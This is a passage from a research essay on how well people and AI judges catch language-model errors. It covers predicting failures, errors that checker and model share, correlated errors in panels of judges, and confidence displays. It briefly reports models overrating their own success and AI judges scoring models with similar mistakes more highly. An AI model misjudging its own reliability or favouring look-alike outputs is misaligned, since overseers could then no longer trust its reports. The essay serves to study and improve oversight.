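In one example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install a car seat is useless, but a person could have misunderstood the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this from early 2024, in which parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as more reasonable. They then showed the reasonable errors to 451 other parents and the unreasonable ones to another 454.

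Parents who saw the unreasonable errors lowered their estimates of the chatbot Dewey's performance by 80% more than parents who saw reasonable errors, and their trust fell by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3% of the other group.

Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents who saw strange errors lost too much trust, since parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. For an overseer, the smaller loss of trust after reasonable errors could be just as much of a problem. The overseer may keep trusting a model after an understandable mistake, even when that mistake is as common and as harmful as a strange one.

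### Making the AI look less human

If people expect humanlike failures partly because an AI seems human, changing its appearance might help them predict its failures. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of maths problems. People got 78% of the easy set right and 23% of the hard set, while the AI got 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more from each set.

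The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would give about 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything ("full adoption") would give 13.2.

Some participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and seemed to type out its answers. For the others, the researchers called the same AI a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms. Full adoption fell from 34% with Morgan to 15% with the black box, and the share of participants who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%.

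The Morgan group had only 59 people and the other had 58, so the fall in full adoption is a difference of about 11 people. An earlier, larger sample also showed less full adoption with the black box, but the best plan was no more popular. The researchers think many people in that sample hadn't realised how much the two sets differed in difficulty, so they told the second sample which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level. Calling the AI a black box also lowered people's expectations of it in general, though the effect on full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

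The change in appearance therefore seems to have helped people notice that the AI did no better on easy problems than on hard ones. Participants did not have to predict which individual problems the AI would fail.

### Whether experience corrects these beliefs

People might make better forecasts after using a system for longer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and participants saw the correct answer after every round.

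Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. One wrong answer should lower their estimate to 63%, but half that change would leave it at about 66%.

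Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because a person who has just watched an assistant fail at grammar has some reason to doubt it elsewhere. In this experiment, though, accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next, and a real chatbot's fluent writing can similarly mislead people about how well it counts objects in a picture.

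Even perfect learning of this kind would teach an overseer only the model's average accuracy on each task. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants already had a good idea of ChatGPT's average accuracy, but this didn't help them predict which problems it would fail.

Everyday experience with AI doesn't seem to help much either. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 300 people predicted in January 2025 what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in ten economic problems, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet. Their average prediction for every problem was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Those with more AI experience were no more accurate. In a follow-up in September 2025, another 300 people predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

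Each person's predictions about GPT-4o also leaned towards their own choices. These problems have no right answers, so the study didn't measure errors. But an overseer with the same habit would expect a model to agree with them whenever they felt sure, even when they were wrong.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Direct instruction may work better than experience. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each one. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again for the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting when the model would fail.

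An earlier study that used the same descriptions found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people got right with the model's help. A person can know the model is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer, so that measure could miss an improvement in anticipating errors.

The new result also has weaknesses. The study had no control group, so some people might have improved only because they considered the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. Teaching also made some predictions worse. Accuracy on one type of question, about moral scenarios, fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. Each type probably had only one or two questions, so these figures are rough.

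As models improve, there may also be fewer weak spots to teach overseers about. Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Models from late 2026 may have few everyday topics on which they fail that often. Even on vision, the worst topic in Kelly and colleagues' test, the average error rate is below one in three, although narrower kinds of picture question could well exceed that.

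### AI systems as forecasters

AI overseers may have to predict failures too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

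In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet on whether other models would solve a problem. The bettors soon learned that some older models failed on tasks such as those with large prime numbers, but they were much worse at predicting which hard problems a current model would fail. The test included few hard problems, so this is only weak evidence that AI forecasters also struggle most with strong models, whose failures are rare.

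### An experiment that seems to be missing

To test directly whether humanlike errors are easier to predict, researchers would have to vary how humanlike a system's errors are and score how well people predict them. No study seems to have done both.

| Study | System people judged | Did it vary how humanlike the errors were? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandul and colleagues | Game-playing agent, 2022 | No | Forecasts of success and failure |
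| Dreyfuss and Raux, maths problems | ChatGPT 3.5, August 2023 | No | Forecasts of success and failure |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting questions | Dewey, early 2024 | Yes | Beliefs about overall performance, trust and use |
| Stringham and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | No | Whether people would use the model for each question |
| Biswas and colleagues | Scripted assistant | No | Beliefs about average accuracy |

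The claim that humanlike errors are easier to anticipate is therefore still an inference. It is based on people being better at predicting other people than AI systems, and on their tendency to expect AI systems to fail where people do.

The inference is plausible for school maths, but there are two reasons to doubt it would help much with commonsense errors. First, people are too optimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants gave ChatGPT a 65% chance of solving even the hardest problems. If ChatGPT had failed exactly those problems, people would have correctly ranked them as the riskiest but still expected it to solve them, so an overseer who checked only the answers they expected to be wrong would have missed every failure.

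The second is that people can usually feel that a maths problem is hard, especially if they have just tried to solve it, but they seldom feel any difficulty when they make a commonsense error. People may therefore be poor at predicting even other people's commonsense errors, though none of these studies tested this.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could script two assistants that each answer 80 of the same 100 everyday questions correctly. One would fail the 20 questions that people most often miss, and the other would fail 20 that almost everyone gets right. Each assistant would have its own group of participants, who would predict half of its answers before seeing any, then study some answers marked right or wrong and predict the rest. A third group would predict how most people answer. If participants predicted the humanlike assistant better from the start,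 their existing ideas about people would be helping. If they did better only after seeing the marked answers, they would have learned its pattern of errors. If they did no better at all, overseers would have little reason to prefer a model with humanlike errors, particularly if those errors are also harder to notice.

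## Do overseers notice errors they share with the model?

An overseer who believes that whales are fish will not notice the error in "a whale is a fish." Overseers who check from memory compare the model's answer with their own, so an error they share with the model looks right to them. Rereading carefully doesn't help much, because they are still comparing the answer with the same mistaken belief.

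### How many errors get through

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions about categories, as in the example that explained kappa, and gets 10 wrong. A checker working alone would get 20 wrong. The checker questions an answer whenever it differs from their own, so they miss an error only if they would have made it too.

| Model errors that the checker shares, which get through | Model errors questioned | Right answers questioned | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
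|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0% |

If the two sets of errors are unrelated, about 2 errors get through, because the checker gets a fifth of all questions wrong. In the top row, checking does slight harm because the checker objects only to right answers. As a result, 11.1% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers before checking.

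Checking helps only if something more reliable than the checker, such as a reference book, settles the disagreements, which leaves only the shared errors. If the checker instead replaced each questioned answer with their own, the final answers would be the checker's, with 20 errors in every row.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the proportion of claims that two answerers both get wrong:

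p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12r. Even a correlation of 0.25 raises the number of errors that get through from 2 to 5 per 100 cases.

With more than two possible answers, fewer errors go unnoticed, because the checker and the model must choose the same wrong answer. If each question has four options, and the checker's and model's errors are unrelated and fall randomly among the wrong options, the checker would miss fewer than one of the model's 10 errors on average.

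The chance that a mistake gets past a randomly chosen checker is roughly the share of people who would make it. About half the participants in Leslie and colleagues' study accepted "all lions have manes", so about half of checkers like them would let it through. Hardly anyone would object if a model said the stew on the table gets warmer, since fewer than 1% of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants chose the right ending.

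Seeing the model's answer often changes the checker's mind, and these figures don't include that effect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, though all had had 20 hours of training in using AI. A checker swayed in this way will also let through errors that they would never have made alone.

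### What people accepted from earlier models

The best-known study of whether people catch language models' errors is now mainly of historical interest. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities and science, and office tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They asked each question in 15 wordings and surveyed people to estimate how likely an average person would be to fail it.

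For nearly every model and task, accuracy fell as questions got harder for people. Human difficulty therefore predicted model errors better here than in Dreyfuss and Raux's study of school maths, where ChatGPT failed easy and hard problems about equally often.

Users still couldn't avoid wrong answers by giving the models only easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier science questions, but this was an exception.

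In a second survey, people marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, including on questions they could tell were hard. Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

Anagrams are an exception because people can check an answer without being able to solve the anagram. About half of people would fail to turn "ngiotuq" into a word, but almost anyone can check the answer "quoting" by comparing the letters. The calculation with 100 questions therefore applies to questions where checking an answer means answering again from memory. Someone who has no idea what the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, is can't check a model's answer just by looking at it.

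That example also shows why the survey is imperfect evidence about shared errors. People may accept a wrong answer because they hold the same mistaken belief or because they have no belief on the subject, and the results don't separate the two. For commonsense questions, where nearly everyone has an opinion, shared beliefs probably explain more of the accepted errors than they did in this study.

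The early models often failed to produce a usable answer, which made the failure obvious. Later models replaced most of these non-answers with plausible wrong answers, and they didn't decline more often as questions got harder. The researchers therefore warned that relying on human oversight of these systems is hazardous.

In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, in *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the computational linguist Pablo Haya reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better on the study's example questions that GPT-4 had failed. But the Universitat Politècnica de València said in a press release that the problems persisted in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zhou and colleagues posted dozens of examples. Because these examples were hand-picked, they can show that errors still happen, but not how often.

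By late 2026, the best models answered at least 96% of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions correctly on a single attempt, so the finding that models are unreliable on easy questions is now much weaker. The finding about non-answers has held up better, since only 4% of wrong responses in that test gave no definite answer. The results about people may have held up best, because better models make fewer errors but don't make overseers better at recognising those that remain.

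### Whether people and models fail on the same cases

People and models are unlikely to make unrelated errors when some questions are harder for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe an example from software, a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently developed versions of a program a million times each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

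Medical studies offer some evidence on whether people and AI make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which breast tumours that were hard for radiologists to diagnose were also hard for an AI system. They also cite Zöller and colleagues, who compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors were more like one another's than like the physicians'. A person may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model, even if the person is somewhat less accurate.

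This advantage depends on who answers first. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model that saw a clinician's suggested diagnoses before answering repeated all of them in 48% of 58 sampled cases. When the model answered first, the figure was 3%. So a checker may add little once it has seen the other's answer, even if their errors are unrelated when they work separately.

### When one model checks another

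Developers often use one language model to check another, sometimes choosing one from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies do make different mistakes. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public ranking and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another.

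On the first set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, as the researchers expected. The errors of more accurate models also matched more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys might explain part of this, because two good models that both answered correctly would count as sharing an error if the key was wrong. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since the errors of nearly every pair of models matched more often than chance would predict.

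Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each of these judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes marked their right answers as wrong.

Goel and colleagues found a related problem when judges read full written answers. Nine models graded 39 other models' answers to difficult exam questions, with no answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

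The judges' preference extended beyond related models. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs. The correlations between similarity and score were 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. They didn't vary how similar the models were to the judges and measure the effect, so this doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, but shared errors are an obvious way it could have.

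Goel and colleagues separately compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, AI checkers have become less independent of the models they check, just as the errors have become harder for people to find. But the models in this comparison, and most of those in Kim and colleagues' study, date from 2024 or earlier.

Choosing a checker from another model family seems to help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. They used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

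The formula helps explain this result, because the correlation affects only the formula's second term, and the first term depends entirely on how often each model is wrong. An overseer choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its maker, since a less accurate model from another company could let through more errors.

### How much a panel of models adds

If one AI checker isn't enough, a developer can use several and take a majority vote. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the vote gets steadily more accurate as the number of checkers grows, provided that each is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated. Language models don't meet the second condition, because their errors are correlated.

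Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. The nine models were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the formula implies that no number of models with the same correlation would be worth as many as 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would almost never happen if their errors were unrelated.

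When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers were therefore far more reliable than this panel's ordinary answers, but much less reliable than the 99.99% that nine independent voters would achieve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for a different panel, in which ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

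In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared a larger panel of 32 models directly with people. They used three sets of 1,000 questions, including the kind Kohli used, and again had 100 human answers to each question. They measured how closely the panel's spread of answers matched the spread among people, rather than counting right and wrong answers.

On the first set, the average squared gap from the full hundred people would be about 0.45 for one randomly chosen person, 0.23 for two and 0.15 for three. The gap for the 32 models was 0.20, so they did about as well as 2.3 people. On the other two sets, they did about as well as 3.8 and 3.4 people. The researchers estimate that adding more similar models would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

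Many of these sentence pairs divide people, and the panel lost marks for failing to reproduce the division, so its low numbers don't mean that two or three people would be more accurate on a question of fact. The more useful finding for an overseer is that adding models to a panel helps little, and choosing them differently can help more. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with models whose errors overlapped less. In all eight cases they tried, they could improve the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the new models were individually less accurate.

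### What agreement is worth

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because both models may have made the same mistake.

The same applies when a model agrees with itself. In a July 2026 audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. The questions came from competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult four-option science questions. The 53 participants, all on a graduate computing course, asked a model each question 50 times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer.

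When a model repeated the same answer more often, that answer was usually more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so a user could learn almost nothing from the model's consistency about whether an answer was right.

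In a smaller test with 48 of the science questions, agreement was more informative for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its most common answer was wrong 37% of the time overall but only 20% of the time when its answers were highly consistent. An overseer therefore needs to measure how informative agreement is for the particular model and kind of question. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and got about half of these questions wrong, so the 48% figure wouldn't apply to a current model or to easy commonsense questions.

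Ding also compared GPT-4.1's wrong answers with those of three Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the difference wasn't statistically significant. The samples are tiny and some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, but the pattern matches that in Kim and colleagues' much larger study.

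Overseers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues showed each model a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

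The contradiction check misses any mistake that two models make consistently. If a model labels "a whale is a fish" true and "a whale is not a fish" false, its answers are consistent, and a second model with the same false belief would give the same answers. Contradiction checks are therefore least likely to find humanlike errors that come from a settled false belief.

### Catching a shared error and missing an alien one

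An overseer can catch an error they share with a model if they check the answer against something other than their own memory. A field guide, for example, lists turtles as reptiles even if the overseer believes they aren't. But an overseer who shares the mistake has no reason to look it up, so the guide helps only if they check every classification, or a random sample, rather than just the ones that seem doubtful.

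AI overseers also do well when they are shown evidence of an error. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026), they caught more than 99% of planted errors when a review that exposed the error was always on screen. They also became more likely to reject correct work when they saw a longer record of how someone had produced it. Because the review was always visible, the experiment did not test whether they would think to look for contrary evidence.

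More time can help when the overseer knows the relevant fact but hasn't used it. In Leslie and colleagues' study of statements like "all ducks lay eggs", people made roughly half as many errors of this kind when they first took a test of the facts. Extra time would not help someone who mistakenly believes that female cardinals are red.

A second checker helps if they don't share the first one's mistake. Two of the Korean pupils, checking separately, would both miss the turtle error about 16% of the time, compared with 40% for one pupil. A checker with different training, such as a vet, would help more, since a vet is unlikely to think a turtle is an amphibian. A second ordinary reader would barely help with the stew question, because nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

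Alien errors are easy to catch only if the checker reads closely. If the checker in the 100-question example reads only half of the answers, they will miss about 5 of the model's 10 errors, even if they would have made none of those errors themselves. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking facts altogether if AI becomes accurate often enough. If they do, even absurd errors could reach customers.

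*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that polished language and citations can also keep evaluators from noticing factual mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent writing software. They were confident in its work but missed defects that had no visible symptoms, because they ran general checks instead of tests designed to expose those defects.

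## Deciding how much to trust and what to check

An overseer who can't check every answer has to decide which ones to accept without checking, and trusting the model the right amount overall isn't enough. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and an overseer accepts 90 answers and rejects 10. The overseer's trust matches the model's accuracy, but if the 10 rejected answers are all correct, the overseer has accepted all 10 of the model's errors.

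Trust calibration means matching how much you rely on a system to how often it is right on that kind of question. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, describes two rates that measure this: how often someone accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The overseer above accepts 80 of the 90 right answers (89%) but catches none of the 10 wrong ones.

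Many studies couldn't detect this problem. Much of the research still asks people for a single overall rating of trust, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). Other studies count how often people go along with the AI's answers, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes. That count would be 90 both for this overseer and for a perfect one who rejected only the wrong answers.

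### How much to conclude from a few errors

If a model miscounts the Ds in a word, that is good evidence that it is bad at counting letters and some evidence that it is bad at similar tasks. An overseer should trust its contract summaries less only if models that miscount letters also tend to summarise contracts badly. Kelly and colleagues found models much weaker on vision than on maths, so a model that often fails at one kind of task may rarely fail at another.

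The absurdity of an error adds little to this. It shows that the model can fail on something easy, which matters to an overseer who assumed that easy questions were safe. But one case can't show how often the model fails on easy questions.

People find it hard to judge each task separately. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants carried their beliefs about the assistant into a new task, and its actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

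A run of humanlike errors can lead an overseer to trust a model too much. If the first five errors they notice are all ones a person might make, they may conclude that the model fails only where people do, and stop checking its answers to questions people find easy. Describing the system in less human terms might weaken that expectation. But even if one in five of the model's errors were unlike a person's, there would be a 33% chance that the first five noticed were all humanlike, assuming the overseer was equally likely to notice either kind.

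Catching humanlike errors also suggests that the overseer has missed others. An overseer who is prone to half of the mistakes people commonly make will miss roughly one humanlike error for each one they catch. If they have caught five, they have probably accepted about five more wrong answers.

### What checking costs

The 100 questions from the kappa example can show how the kind of error affects the cost of checking. The most common human answer is wrong on 20 of them, and the model gets 10 wrong. Suppose it costs $0.10 to compare an answer with what one already knows and $1 to look it up. These prices are invented. The table shows how many of the model's 10 errors each check would catch.

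| The model's errors | Read all 100 answers ($10) | Look up the 20 questions people find hard ($20) | Do both ($30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humanlike | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All alien | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Five of each | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Looking up all 100 answers would also catch every error, but it would cost $100. Looking up 20 at random would catch two on average.

An overseer who knows the model's error profile may be able to drop one of the checks. They could learn it by looking up every answer in one batch of 100, which costs $70 more than doing both checks. If all the errors turn out to be alien, reading alone will save $20 on each later batch, recovering the $70 after four batches. If they are all humanlike, lookups alone will save $10 a batch, recovering it after seven. But ten errors is a small sample. If a fifth of the model's errors were humanlike, there would still be an 11% chance of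 finding none among ten, so it would be wise to keep looking up a few of the hard questions.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- The overseer shares every common human mistake. Someone who shared only half would catch about half of the humanlike errors by reading.
- The overseer knows which 20 questions people find hard, although their own sense of difficulty is a poor guide.
- Looking an answer up always settles it correctly.
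- It costs nothing to settle an objection that comes up in reading.
- The overseer pays perfect attention to every answer.

Reading costs more when you include the cost of checking the overseer's objections. With five errors of each kind, an overseer who read everything would object to the five alien errors and to 15 right answers on questions where they were mistaken themselves. Looking up all 20 disputed answers would raise the cost of reading to $30 and still catch only five errors. Looking up the 20 hard questions settles most of those objections anyway, so doing both costs $35 and catches all ten errors.

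The least realistic assumption is that the overseer pays perfect attention, and attention will probably get worse as models improve and errors become rarer. If a batch contained only one humanlike error and one alien one, the two checks would still cost $30, and the overseer would read 100 answers to find a single mistake.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that more reliable AI can make it harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, people who overrate an AI system may put in so much less effort that a more capable system produces worse results. People who underrate it still benefit from a better system, but less than they could. The model shows that a more capable system can produce worse results, but not how often this happens. To check whether an overseer is still vigilant,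 a manager could plant a few known errors and count how many the overseer reports.

### Showing how confident the model is

A model's confidence might help an overseer choose which answers to look up. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this confidence people can infer from a model's answers. They calculated confidence from the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Then 122 people read the models' answers and explanations, without seeing those figures, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

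The researchers compared how well the models' confidence and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

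The 179 people in that second experiment saw explanations written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

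Better estimates did not lead to better answers, because most participants didn't know the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Not knowing the subject matters less for an overseer who can look things up, since they only need to know which answers to doubt.

Real confidence displays have had disappointing results even when people could look things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information, and the other three saw scores for either the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Everyone could search the web.

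None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Those who saw scores for each word agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people with no display. Those who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. So people seem to have partly substituted the step scores for outside checking, when they should have used them to decide what to check. The researchers suspect that the scores were too confident to be much help. They also calculated each type of score differently, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail or the method of calculation caused the differences.

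Confidence scores that are accurate on average can still be poor at picking out errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Withholding its least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining answers were wrong would discard more than half of its right answers.

Confidence is probably least useful when a model has learned a mistake thoroughly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that a model asked the same question repeatedly can reproduce an error with high confidence. Asking for the confidence score in a different but equivalent way could also change which answers fell below a cutoff. The paper recommends using confidence to decide what to verify elsewhere, and not as evidence that an answer is true. A common misconception in the training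 text could plausibly produce a confident error, so an overseer should check answers on topics where models are known to make mistakes, even when the model sounds sure.

### Records of past errors

An overseer could also use a record of the model's past errors, sorted by topic, to choose what to look up. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which topics are worth a warning. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall under the topic, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers on the topic divided by the number of right ones.

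Suppose six of a model's ten errors come from 12 questions about sea animals. That topic has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 1, so an overseer who looked up those 12 answers would catch six errors. "Animals" might cover all ten errors, but if 80 of the questions are about animals, its error ratio is only 0.14, and a warning about animals would be too broad to save the overseer much work.

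Stringham and colleagues also tested whether software could find such topics. They asked GPT-4o to describe what a model's wrong answers had in common, then scored how closely its descriptions matched known weak spots. The descriptions scored 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5, depending on the model and the questions. Those from the method used in an earlier, failed attempt to teach people about a model's errors scored 2.4 to 3.1, so poor descriptions may be one reason that attempt failed.

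Even with good descriptions, the overseer has to recognise which questions they apply to, and participants in the teaching study sometimes got this wrong. A program that flagged the listed topics might do better. Either way, the record needs updating whenever the model changes.

### Asking a model where it, or a person, will fail

Barkan and colleagues found every model overconfident about its own success. They also tested whether models would learn from failure by offering each one nine coding jobs in a row. The model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure and could turn any job down. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them.

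Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the jobs. It didn't get better at telling which jobs it could do, but it could already tell to some extent, so being choosier raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Asking models to rate the effort a task requires, or their own ability, may help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that these ratings often predicted failure better than the models' stated confidence.

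A model may know no more about itself than another model would. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests of things like whether they would give in when a user pushed back. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. These tests measured conduct rather than factual errors, but they give an overseer little reason to prefer a model's forecast about itself to a second model's.

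The earlier estimate assumed that the overseer already knew which questions people find hard. A model might also help by listing them, but its list may be unreliable. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions in medicine, English and maths. The ratings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with difficulty for students. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The ratings were also barely better than chance at predicting which questions the models themselves would get wrong.

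Combining ratings helped somewhat. Averaging GPT-5's ratings across several prompts, including some that told it to imagine a weak or strong student, raised its correlation to 0.47. Combining the ratings of the 14 best models gave about 0.66, according to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*. Models might do better with everyday misconceptions, since people have written a lot about them.

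Surveying people would give a more reliable list, but if 20 people each answered a question for $0.10, the survey would cost $2, twice the price of looking the answer up. A survey therefore makes sense only if the same questions, or close variants, keep coming up.

### Humanlike errors or better checks

Schneier and Sanders suggested two responses to alien errors: training models to make more humanlike mistakes, and building safeguards suited to machines.

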